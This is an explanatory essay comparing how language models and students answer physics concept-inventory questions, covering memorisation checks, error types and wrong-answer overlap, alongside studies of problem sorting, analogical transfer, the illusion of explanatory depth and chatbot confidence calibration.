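GPT-5.2, released later in 2025, scored 86% in Reid and Galloway's test, well above the 60% that ChatGPT scored in January 2023. But this is evidence of Newtonian thinking only if the model worked out the answers.

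### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The Force Concept Inventory is more than thirty years old, and its questions and answers have long been online. A model trained on them might reproduce the answers without using any physics, a problem researchers call contamination.

Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model memorised it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for memorisation by rewording questions, since a model that relies on familiar wording should do worse when the wording changes. On 100 questions from MMLU, GPT-4o scored 59% with the original wording, 68% with paraphrases and 59% with indirect references, so at least on average it did not depend on the original wording.

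The early physics studies made smaller checks. Kortemeyer changed the setting of one question and the order of its options, and ChatGPT still got it right. West found that Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used for training, did not cover the websites most likely to hold solutions.

But GPT-4 did worse when West rewrote a problem about objects rolling off a table as a parent's casual question. The parent asked whether a toddler's big toy truck flew further than a small car because it was bulkier. GPT-4 answered that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which carried it further. Mass makes no difference if both toys leave the table at the same speed and air resistance is negligible. West concedes that this version is harder, because a good answer must consider that the parent may have pushed the truck faster.

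Isomorphic questions, which test the same physics with different surface details, are a stricter check. Reid and Galloway, at the University of Edinburgh, chose five standalone questions from the inventory that need no diagram and wrote an isomorphic version of each. Their slides do not label the scores clearly enough to compare the old and new questions. They conclude that recent models are almost flawless on basic introductory physics but sometimes give 99% confidence ratings to answers that are always wrong.

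A clear drop on the new questions could mean that a model had memorised the old answers, or that its knowledge is tied to particular settings, as students' knowledge can be. Most students who chose the right path for a projectile missed the isomorphic rocket question, and nobody attributes that to memorised answers. A test that has never been online avoids this ambiguity.

### A test the models had not seen

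Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used such a test, the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. It has 21 questions about how motion looks from different viewpoints, such as from a moving boat. The questions and answers were not online when the researchers tested the models in December 2025 and January 2026. They compared the models' answers with those of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, who had taken the test in Italian after their course.

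GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received screenshots of an English translation of the test. Each model answered every question 30 times in separate prompts, giving 1,890 responses in total. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while the students averaged 62%. GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to turn off its reasoning mode to set its temperature. With reasoning on, it scored about 85%. The models can't have got these scores by memorising the answers, though their training data surely included textbooks that covered the underlying physics.

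The prompt told each model to describe the picture, then reason through the physics, then choose an answer. This let the researchers separate three kinds of error. A visual error is a wrong description of the picture, a reasoning error is wrong physics, and a coordination error is a final answer that doesn't follow from what the model wrote before it. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on 180 responses, and one of them coded the rest.

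Visual errors were the most common, and they usually don't indicate a knowing–doing gap. In question 4, a drone flies at right angles to a boat's course, and the task is to work out how its speed appears from the boat. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the drone also appears to drift backwards at 3 metres per second. Its apparent speed is therefore √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second. This is higher than its actual speed, as it would be whatever the two speeds were.

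About 84% of the students got this right. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. It had misread the picture as showing the drone flying partly along the boat's course. It applied the right physics to that misreading, and its answer would be reasonable if the drone were flying that way. For example, a drone flying at 4 metres per second in the same direction as the boat would appear to move at only 1 metre per second.

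Other errors look more like a knowing–doing gap. Question 6 asks how an apple falling from a tree appears to someone on an accelerating train. In one run, GPT-5.2 correctly explained that the apple would seem to speed up along a straight line, but then concluded that its path must be a parabola because it was a projectile. The response is internally incoherent, but its wrong answer was also the most common choice among students. The parabola was chosen by 43% of them, while 40% answered correctly.

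Question 17 is about a free-falling pendulum with a rigid rod. GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 18 of 30 runs. In the other 12, it argued that the weight on the end would move in a straight line, which the rod makes impossible, and then chose a parabola as the closest option. The researchers coded these answers as both reasoning and coordination errors. The format may partly explain the coordination error, though, since a student whose own answer isn't among the options also has to pick one.

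The models could also be right for the wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 responses to question 15 but chose the correct answer every time. The score alone doesn't show this, just as it doesn't show when students pick a Newtonian option for a non-Newtonian reason.

The table covers the 11 questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong at least once with reasoning off. The last column compares the model's most common wrong answer on each question with the students'.

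| Question | GPT-5.2 correct, reasoning off | GPT-5.2 correct, high reasoning | Students correct | Same favourite wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 93% | 87% | yes |
| 2 | 77% | 97% | 78% | no |
| 4 | 0% | 13% | 84% | no |
| 6 | 87% | 90% | 40% | yes |
| 10 | 77% | 70% | 76% | yes |
| 13 | 97% | 100% | 75% | yes |
| 15 | 7% | 90% | 21% | no |
| 16 | 3% | 13% | 39% | no |
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 31% | no |
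| 20 | 10% | 50% | 53% | no |
| 21 | 43% | 93% | 81% | no |

Reasoning largely eliminated the errors on questions 17 and 21, where GPT-5.2 had read the pictures correctly but got the physics wrong. This suggests that it had the relevant knowledge but needed to work through the problem to use it. Reasoning helped much less on questions 4 and 16, where misread pictures caused most of the errors. Question 15 was an exception, since most of its errors were also visual but reasoning raised accuracy from 7% to 90%. On question 20, GPT-5.2 did better with medium reasoning (63%) than with high reasoning.

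Wording also affected GPT-5.2's score on question 1. The first English version used the technical word "comoving", and the model answered correctly once in 30 runs. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", it answered correctly 24 times. The table uses the second version. Since the students had read the question in Italian, the first result is weak evidence of how their grasp of physics differs from the model's.

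A supplement to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* includes a rerun with Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. The model's accuracy was 100% on question 20, up from 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, but 17% on question 4, down from 40%. The researchers also changed the temperature and reasoning settings, so the newer model may not account for all of the differences. No one seems to have published results on this test for later models.

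### Do models choose the students' wrong answers?

Tufino and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce students' usual mistakes. As the table shows, GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer matched the students' on four of the 11 questions. If each question has three or four wrong options, random choice would produce about three or four matches. GPT-5.2 usually answered the four matching questions correctly. On the six questions where it gave its most common wrong answer in at least 40% of runs, that answer never matched the students'.

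Counting wrong answers instead of questions makes the overlap look even smaller. Of GPT-5.2's 168 wrong answers, between 16 and 37 (10% to 22%) matched the students' most common wrong answer, which is less than random choice would give. But most of the 168 came from a few questions whose pictures the model misread, so the figure may not apply to other tests.

A much larger study found considerable overlap between models' and students' wrong answers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested ten text-only Qwen and Llama models from 2024 on 3,202 four-option questions, 636 of them in physics, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model chose a wrong letter, it matched the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the three wrong options. They don't report physics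 results separately.

Liu and colleagues also give partial credit for choosing a wrong answer that is popular but not the most popular. Their alignment score for a question is:

alignment score = share of students who chose the model's wrong answer ÷ share who chose the most popular wrong answer

In their example, 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, all of them wrong. A model that chooses C scores 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A model that chose among the three wrong answers at random would average (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.72, so the tested models' averages of 0.73 to 0.80 may not show close agreement with students. Liu and colleagues give no random baseline for the real questions, so the share of matches with the students' most common wrong answer is easier to interpret.

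That share depends on how researchers obtain the model's answer. Liu and colleagues also calculated how likely each model was to produce the full text of each option when it saw only the question. By this measure, the model's most likely wrong answer matched the one students chose most often only 39% to 44% of the time, slightly above chance.

Other studies have found weaker agreement. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models with people on reading, history and economics questions. They adjusted each model's confidence to fit the human answers as closely as possible, but almost none of the models predicted people's choices significantly better than a simple formula that treated all the wrong options as equally popular. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used models to simulate mathematics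 students, and their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on about 31% to 47% of questions.

The disagreement may have arisen because the models made different kinds of error. Liu and colleagues' models chose a letter without writing out any reasoning, so they could have been drawn to options that sound right, much as students are. Most of GPT-5.2's errors came from misreading drawings. The distractors in a concept inventory are written for people who see the picture correctly but misunderstand the physics, so there is no reason to expect a model that misreads the picture to choose the same wrong answers as students.

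Greater accuracy doesn't seem to make a model's errors less human-like. In Liu and colleagues' study, the largest Qwen model made the fewest mistakes, but its mistakes matched the students' most common wrong answer more often than the other models' did.

### One model 30 times and 267 people once

Tufino and colleagues also found that each model's answers were concentrated on fewer options than the students' answers. They measured this with Shannon entropy:

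H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. H is 0 if every answer is the same and 2 if answers are spread evenly over four options. In its conclusion, the paper takes the concentration of the models' errors as a sign that these errors arise in a qualitatively different way from students' misconceptions.

The entropy comparison is weak evidence for this, because it includes correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 17 of the 21 questions correctly in every run, so its entropy on those 17 was 0. A class that averages 62% can't have entropy that low, however its wrong answers are distributed. The result therefore partly reflects the models' higher scores.

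GPT-5.2 was very consistent even in its wrong answers. On eight of the 11 questions in the table, it chose the same wrong option every time it made a mistake. GPT-4o behaved similarly in Kortemeyer and colleagues' study. When it got a question wrong in all three attempts, it gave the same wrong answer each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

But students' errors cluster too. On 17 of Tufino and colleagues' 21 questions, about half or more of the students' wrong answers went to a single option. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, looked at wrong answers on another mechanics test. On the questions where wrong answers were most concentrated, most went to the option that matched a misconception already documented in interviews. We would therefore expect a shared human misconception to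 concentrate wrong answers, so concentration alone can't show that an error is not human.

The samples are also a problem, because thirty runs of one model resemble asking one person the same question 30 times, while the answers of 267 students also reflect differences in what those students believe. Suppose 100 students all get a question wrong, with 40 choosing B, 30 choosing C and 30 choosing D, and each would choose the same option if asked again. The class's errors would look scattered, but any one student, asked 30 times, would answer as consistently as GPT-5.2 did about the drone. Tufino and colleagues point out that the two sets of answers are constructed differently and call their comparison exploratory, but they state their conclusion more confidently.

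Real students are less consistent than those in the example. Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues gave the Force Concept Inventory to 100 students twice in one week, with no mechanics teaching in between, and 31% of the answers changed. When Davenport retested introductory students on another mechanics inventory after four weeks, they gave the same answer to only about 60% of the questions. These results complicate Halloun and Hestenes's finding that students nearly always repeated their written answers in interviews.

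For comparison, two runs of GPT-5.2 picked at random would give different answers to about 17% or 18% of Tufino and colleagues' questions. GPT-5.2 may therefore be more consistent than a typical student, but the tests differ, and a student who is unsure of more answers has more answers that might change. Nobody in these studies asked one person the same question 30 times, and memory would make the results of such an experiment hard to interpret.

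A group of different models would be more like a class of students. Even the three that Tufino and colleagues tested did not all make the same mistakes. On question 16, both Gemini models favoured one wrong answer and GPT-5.2 favoured another. On question 15, only GPT-5.2 went wrong. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) covers 189 models and finds that the wrong options a model chooses carry substantial information beyond its score. Pooled answers from that many models could look as scattered as a class's, even if each model were perfectly consistent.

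The content of GPT-5.2's errors is better evidence that it differs from students than the concentration of those errors. Most of the students understood the drone picture well enough to answer correctly, but GPT-5.2 misread it every time. However, this is a difference in reading pictures, and it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 fails to use a law it knows in a way that no student would.

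## Sorting physics problems by appearance or by principle

Halloun and Hestenes's students often failed to notice that the same principle applies to a projectile and a rocket. To study what people think physics problems have in common, some psychologists have asked them to sort the problems into piles.

### The 1981 experiment

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, recruited eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics as novices and eight advanced PhD students in physics as experts. Each person received 24 cards, each with a typed textbook problem, and grouped the problems by how similarly they would solve them. Nobody had pencil and paper, so they could not work out the solutions first. Afterwards they sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

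Experts and novices made almost the same number of groups, about eight or nine each, and both sorted the cards much the same way when they repeated the task. But six of the eight novices had a group for springs and four had one for inclined planes, while six of the eight experts had a group for Newton's second law and six had one for energy. The objects, layout and technical words in a problem are called its surface features, and the principle that solves it is called its deep feature.

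The novices grouped problems about inclined planes together. The experts put a problem about an inclined plane with one about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. For example, suppose a 2-kilogram block slides down a smooth ramp from a height of 0.8 metres. If gravity pulls with 10 newtons per kilogram, the block loses 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16 joules of potential energy. Now suppose a spring with a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, squeezed by 0.2 metres, pushes the same block across a smooth table. The spring loses ½ × 800 × 0.2² = 16 joules. In both cases the lost energy becomes energy of motion, ½mv², so the block reaches 4 metres per second.

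For a second experiment, Chi and colleagues put together 20 problems for which sorting by appearance would often produce different groups than sorting by principle. Two of them were identical except for the final question. In both, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in one version and the man's speed when he hits the ground in the other.

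Say the man weighs 60 kilograms, the block weighs 40 and the drop is 4 metres. Newton's second law is the natural way to find the tension. Gravity pulls 200 newtons harder on the man's side, and the total mass is 100 kilograms, so everything accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The man's weight is 600 newtons and the net force on him is 60 × 2 = 120 newtons, so the tension is 480 newtons. Conservation of energy is a quicker way to find the speed. The man loses 2,400 joules of potential energy and the block gains 1,600. The remaining 800 joules become the kinetic energy of the combined 100 kilograms, which gives a speed of 4 metres per second.

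The speed can also be found from the acceleration, so this version can be solved without using energy. Chi and colleagues acknowledged that some of their problems had two solutions, and they classified each of those problems by the solution an assistant found simplest or most elegant.

They reported how one person at each of several levels of expertise sorted these cards. The novice sorted by appearance. He labeled one group "Conservation of Energy", but its two problems mainly required conservation of momentum and mentioned energy only in their wording. A fourth-year physics student sorted by principle but split the force problems into separate groups for pulleys, springs and inclined planes. A professor's groups matched the intended principles for all but one problem, though he had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the problems for another task.

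### How a known principle can stay unused

Chi and colleagues propose that a category gives access to a set of related knowledge, which they call a schema. A few words in a problem suggest a category, the category brings certain facts and methods to mind, and the person uses these to make sense of the rest of the problem. Someone who thinks "inclined plane" may therefore start looking for angles and friction, and never think of a principle they already know.

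To find out what these bundles contain, the researchers gave two experts and two novices three minutes to talk about each of several categories. When the category was inclined planes, one novice talked about the angle, the block's mass and the friction. He mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, as something a problem might involve rather than a method he would use. The experts gave methods along with the conditions for using them. For example, one said he would use conservation of energy if the plane is smooth.

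In the last experiment, two physicists and two novices who had earned an A in mechanics described how they would approach each problem. In one problem, a block falls onto a spring and compresses it as far as it will go. A physicist thought of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. A novice connected the fall with the formula for weight, F = Mg, and the spring with the formula for its force, F = kx, and set the two equal.

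Suppose the block weighs 1 kilogram and falls 0.4 metres onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. The novice's method gives 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 metres. The two forces balance at that point, but the block is still moving and keeps compressing the spring. At the lowest point, the spring has stored all the energy the block has lost, so 10 × (0.4 + x) = ½ × 100 × x², and x is 0.4 metres. The novice's answer is a quarter of the correct one, though both his formulas are correct.

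This looks like a knowing–doing gap, since a student with an A in mechanics could presumably state the law of conservation of energy. But Chi and colleagues did not ask him to state it, and they inferred his reasoning from what he said aloud. They describe their studies as exploratory.

They also found that the two groups pay attention to much the same words. When eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the words the experts chose were nearly always ones that novices chose too. The experts seem to infer more from those words. For example, they might take "dropped" to mean that the problem compares the situation before and after an event, which suggests a conservation law.

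### Larger classes

Eight novices are too few to represent beginners in general. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2011) asked 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors to categorize 25 problems. They counted a category as good if it named the principle needed to solve the problem. On one set of problems, students in a calculus-based course put 34% in good categories, and students in an algebra-based course, mostly future health workers, put 19%. Many of the calculus-based students did as well as some of the graduate students, and the professors did far better than either group.

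Most of the original cards no longer exist, but Mason and Singh recovered seven of the problems and gave them to one algebra-based class. The calculus-based class sorted only new problems. A companion paper, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, compares the algebra-based students with the original volunteers. The table gives the share of people who used each category.

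| Category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | Algebra-based, seven original problems (109) | Calculus-based, new problems (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | 0–13% | 19% | 18% |
| Pulleys | 38% | 0–13% | 16% | 2% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Newton's laws | 0–13% | 75% | 18% | 38% |
| Energy principles | 0–13% | 75% | 31% | 73% |

Chi and colleagues listed only the categories that at least two people in a group used, so one of their eight novices in 1981 may have used Newton's second law or energy principles even though neither is listed. The table therefore gives a range of 0–13% for unlisted categories. Mason and Singh write that none of the novices used either category, and they find this hard to reconcile with their own results. If 31% of beginners use energy principles, a group of eight would include at most one such person about a quarter of the time.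 Chance alone can't plausibly explain the difference from the calculus-based class, though those students sorted different problems.

Sorting can also understate what students know. Some students Mason and Singh interviewed put problems under "friction" even though they apparently realized that Newton's second law would solve them. One explained that "force" seemed too vague because so many problems involve forces. The professors were more comfortable with such broad categories. Sorting problems poorly therefore isn't enough to show a knowing–doing gap.

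Some of the professors also chose the wrong principle for a problem, though those whom Mason and Singh asked to reconsider could correct themselves. Mason and Singh also describe a study in which Reif and Allen asked physics professors at Berkeley about a swinging pendulum. Many answered that its acceleration is zero at the lowest point. In fact, it is accelerating towards the pivot there, because it moves along an arc. The answer would be right for a block oscillating on a spring as it passes the middle. These professors surely knew that circular motion involves acceleration. Mason and Singh suggest that they answered from a familiar type of problem instead of reasoning about the pendulum.

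In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to judge whether two physics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on physical principles, but misleading surface similarities made their judgements worse.

### The result depends on the cards

Attempts to repeat the 1981 experiment fail more often than not, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers reported in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012). Failed attempts tend to go unpublished, so the published record probably makes the result look more reliable than it is.

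Wolf and his co-authors asked 18 physics professors and 23 novices to sort 50 problems. They objected to comparing only the names and sizes of groups, as Chi and colleagues had mostly done. Two people might each have an "energy" group of five problems but agree on only two of them. So they measured the distance between two people's sorts by counting the pairs of problems that one person put together and the other did not. If you put problems A, B and C in one group, and I put A with B but leave C by itself, we disagree about A and C and about B and C, so the distance between us is 2. (When people put a problem in several groups, the measure also counts how often each pair appears together.)

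People differed most in the number and size of the groups they made, which had little to do with physics. Some, whom the researchers call stackers, made a few large groups and often put a problem in more than one. Others, whom they call spreaders, made many small groups. Professors and novices could be either. Expertise was the second-largest source of variation, but a small study could easily miss it.

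The choice of problems also affects the results. Wolf and colleagues describe an earlier study by Veldhuis, who gave four sets of cards to 94 beginners, five intermediate students and 20 professors. Two of the sets contained ordinary textbook problems, and Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from them. He designed the other two so that each problem had one clear surface feature and one clear principle. With these, the professors sorted by principle, as in 1981, but the beginners' behaviour was more complex than sorting by appearance.

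In his dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), Wolf looked for smaller sets of problems that separate experts from novices. He found that a surprisingly small set works if the problems are easy, come from a wide range of chapters and require different kinds of solution. He writes that researchers have to "rig" the cards. This is legitimate, since any test needs suitable questions, but results from such cards don't show how often appearances mislead students on ordinary homework. Alcock and Simpson's error rates similarly depended on which sequences they chose.

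### Remembering a solution without using it

A physics student who overlooks a principle may never have learned it properly. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) could check whether people remembered the solution they failed to use. Their participants memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from every direction, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they arrive at the same time.

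The participants then worked on a medical problem. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do this will also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays will not affect the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, only 8% of people who had not read a story thought of it.

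In another experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones and wrote out all three. Twelve then received a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved the medical problem. Of the 15 who received no hint, only three solved it, and two of those three had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling more than 70% of its details on average.

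Of the 15 students without a hint, 12 (80%) failed to use a solution that most of them probably remembered. This is close to a failure rate conditional on knowing the solution, although remembering what a general did is not the same as being able to state the principle behind it. The rate was lower among 37 other students who memorised only the fortress story, of whom 43% solved the problem without a hint and another 32% solved it after one. Some of them had started on the medical problem before reading the story, but this made them no more likely to notice the connection. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison and also found that a hint helped significantly.

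The hint told people to look for a relevant story without saying which one to use or how it applied, and for most of them that was enough. Their main difficulty was noticing that the story was relevant, the first of Ryle's two steps. GPT-4o's failure with the rhyme was different, because its prompt named the scheme. A better human comparison is Edwards and Ward's mathematics students, who misapplied definitions they had in front of them.

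### GPT-5 sorts an exam

Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, gave a version of the sorting task to GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. He used 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams, one for each semester of an introductory physics course he had helped teach. The questions did not come from a textbook, so the model had probably not seen them in that form. He uploaded all 60 together and asked the model to sort them "based on similarity of solution".

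The model produced 18 categories, including "Forces & Newton's laws", "Momentum & collisions", "Fluids & buoyancy", "Circuits" and "Optics". It made a separate category for an administrative question that contained no physics. No category was for ramps, springs or pulleys, and Kortemeyer concludes that the result is "not novice-like".

That seems right, but many of the categories could be chapter titles. In an exam covering a year of physics, a question about a lens almost always belongs under optics and a question about a resistor under circuits, so sorting by appearance would often produce the same groups as sorting by principle. The model did put questions about rotational energy under energy instead of rotation, which is some evidence that it used principles. Cards like Veldhuis's, which show the same objects with different principles, would be a much stricter test.

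Kortemeyer reports only one sort, and nobody else sorted the same questions, so we can't tell whether beginners would have produced similar categories. This is a serious gap because people's results depend heavily on which cards they sort, as Kortemeyer knows from working on the stackers and spreaders study.

GPT-5 Thinking also answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly. Most of its mistakes involved circuit diagrams or drawings that students were supposed to make with a ruler. As with GPT-5.2 and the drone, trouble with pictures may explain more of the errors than trouble with physics.

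Kortemeyer also gave the model a problem in which changes to the story can mislead students. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in a lift, and the lift and scale together weigh 815 kilograms. The cable pulls upwards with a force of 9,410 newtons. Students must work out what the scale reads, first for the woman on Earth, then for the woman on the Moon with the same pull in the cable, and finally for a 12-kilogram toddler on Earth.

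The cable supports and accelerates the total mass, and the scale does the same for the person's share of it. The reading is therefore 60/875 of 9,410, or 645 newtons. Gravity does not appear in this formula, so the reading is the same on the Moon. With the toddler, the total mass is only 827 kilograms, so the reading is 12/827 of 9,410, or 137 newtons. Because the toddler has a fifth of the woman's mass, it is tempting to divide 645 by five, but the resulting answer of 129 ignores the change in total mass.

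GPT-5 Thinking got all three parts right and pointed out that gravity cancels. In West's 2023 test, a story about a toddler's toy truck led GPT-4 to a wrong answer. The two problems are too different to show whether the models improved, and Kortemeyer had published the lift problem years earlier, so it may have been in GPT-5 Thinking's training data. His paper does not report how many students get all three parts right.

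## Believing one can explain how a thing works

Mazur's physics students could at least recite Newton's third law, but people often can't explain how everyday devices work, and they don't realise this until they try. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Rating a zipper twice

*Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

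1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand each of 48 things, including a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work, and rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires knowing the mechanism, and rate again.
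5. They read an expert's explanation and rate again.

Someone who gives a zipper a 5 may write that the slider pushes two rows of teeth together, then find they have no idea why the teeth stay together once the slider has passed. (The slider brings the rows together at an angle, so that each tooth hooks into the gap opposite, and the teeth can't unhook while the rows lie straight.)

People rated their understanding of how things work significantly lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), stories (such as film plots) and procedures (such as baking a cake). Ratings fell much less for facts and stories, and not at all for procedures. If people were overconfident about everything, all of these ratings should have fallen too.

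Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes of the illusion. People may mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how they work, which would make the illusion stronger for a bicycle than for a computer. They also seldom have to explain devices, and an explanation has no obvious point at which it is complete, whereas if you try to name the capital of Peru, you find out at once whether you can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI could quickly tell them.

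Another possible cause is the wording of the first rating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. People may therefore rate how well they can use a zipper, and realize that the researchers meant its mechanism only when they have to write an explanation.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this with 83 undergraduates, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding, as in the original study, and others rated their understanding of the physical workings. The second wording shrank the later drop in ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations, and for the pump the illusion disappeared. So a good part of the drop seems to come from people answering a different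 question at the start than they do later.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that trying to explain a zipper also made people report knowing less about how snow forms. Explaining one thing badly may make people more modest in general, so the drop may not measure what they discover about the particular device either.

### Where the chain goes on a bicycle

In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's knowledge of bicycles by asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an unfinished sketch. She then asked them to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures, in case poor drawing had caused their mistakes.

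She counted only errors that would seriously impair a real bicycle. The most common error was looping the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. The table gives the share of people who made at least one error on each task, and their average rating of their own knowledge on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | People | Drawing error | Wrong picture | Rating before | Rating after |
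|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle to copy | 58 | 16% | 12% | – | – |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Most of the experts cycled at least weekly, while about four-fifths of the non-experts in the first two groups rarely or never did. But riding more often doesn't seem to be enough, since the thirty non-experts in those groups who cycled at least once a month did about as well as the rest. Men made far fewer errors than women, and male non-experts did about as well as female experts. The second group did worse than the first largely because it included more women.

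The non-experts' ratings fell only slightly, and the drops were not statistically significant. This may be because drawing a chain in the wrong place feels much like drawing it in the right one. By contrast, someone who writes "and then the teeth lock somehow" can see that something is missing.

### Political policies

Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the idea to politics in 2013, in work that Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. They asked people to explain in detail how certain policies would work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Neither change occurred when people listed reasons for their preferences instead.

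In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three preregistered attempts to replicate this result. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate.

### Which failure in models this resembles

The illusion of explanatory depth differs from potemkin understanding, although in both cases someone seems to understand a thing and doesn't. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to use it. A person who overrates their knowledge of zippers can't give a correct explanation, so a failure rate calculated only from cases with a correct explanation would leave them out.

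Many of Lawson's participants could ride a bicycle but could not show how it works, which is the opposite of a knowing–doing gap. Among those who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride.

The illusion is therefore a baseline for how well a model judges its own ability to explain something, but not for failures to apply a good explanation or for false accounts of how it reached an answer.

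Lawson describes a failure of her own that is much closer to GPT-4o's. She had been diving with lead belts for years when she offered to fetch some from a boat a few metres away. She put on her own belt, which she knew was adjusted to make her only just buoyant, took another in each hand, got into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She had all the knowledge she needed, but she used it only after dropping the extra two belts. This is a single anecdote, but few people would conclude from it that she didn't understand what lead does in water.

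Some research on the illusion does include an application task. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read clear explanations of an AI system's decisions. They felt they understood the system but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. They read the explanations rather than producing them, so this isn't quite a knowing–doing gap either.

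### Confidence before and after a task

No one seems to have published a study that puts a language model through Rozenblit and Keil's procedure of rating, explaining and rating again. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) used the closest design in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. They asked people and chatbots to predict how many questions they would get right and, afterwards, to estimate how many they had got right.

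They used three tasks. In a drawing game, players had to identify 20 quick sketches. In a trivia game, they judged whether 22 quantities were above or below a given number, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024 (69 did). The last task had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that had never been online. Each task began with a short practice round in which players learned the correct answers. Blind guessing would get about 11 trivia questions and 15 university questions right.

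Between 110 and 164 people did each task. Each model did the drawing game 30 times and each of the other tasks 100 times. The table gives the average number of questions.

| Task | Who | Predicted | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
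| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

In the drawing game, Gemini identified an average of fewer than one sketch in 20, then estimated that it had identified 14. ChatGPT-4 did as well as people and predicted its score about as accurately as they did, but it became much more overconfident after playing.

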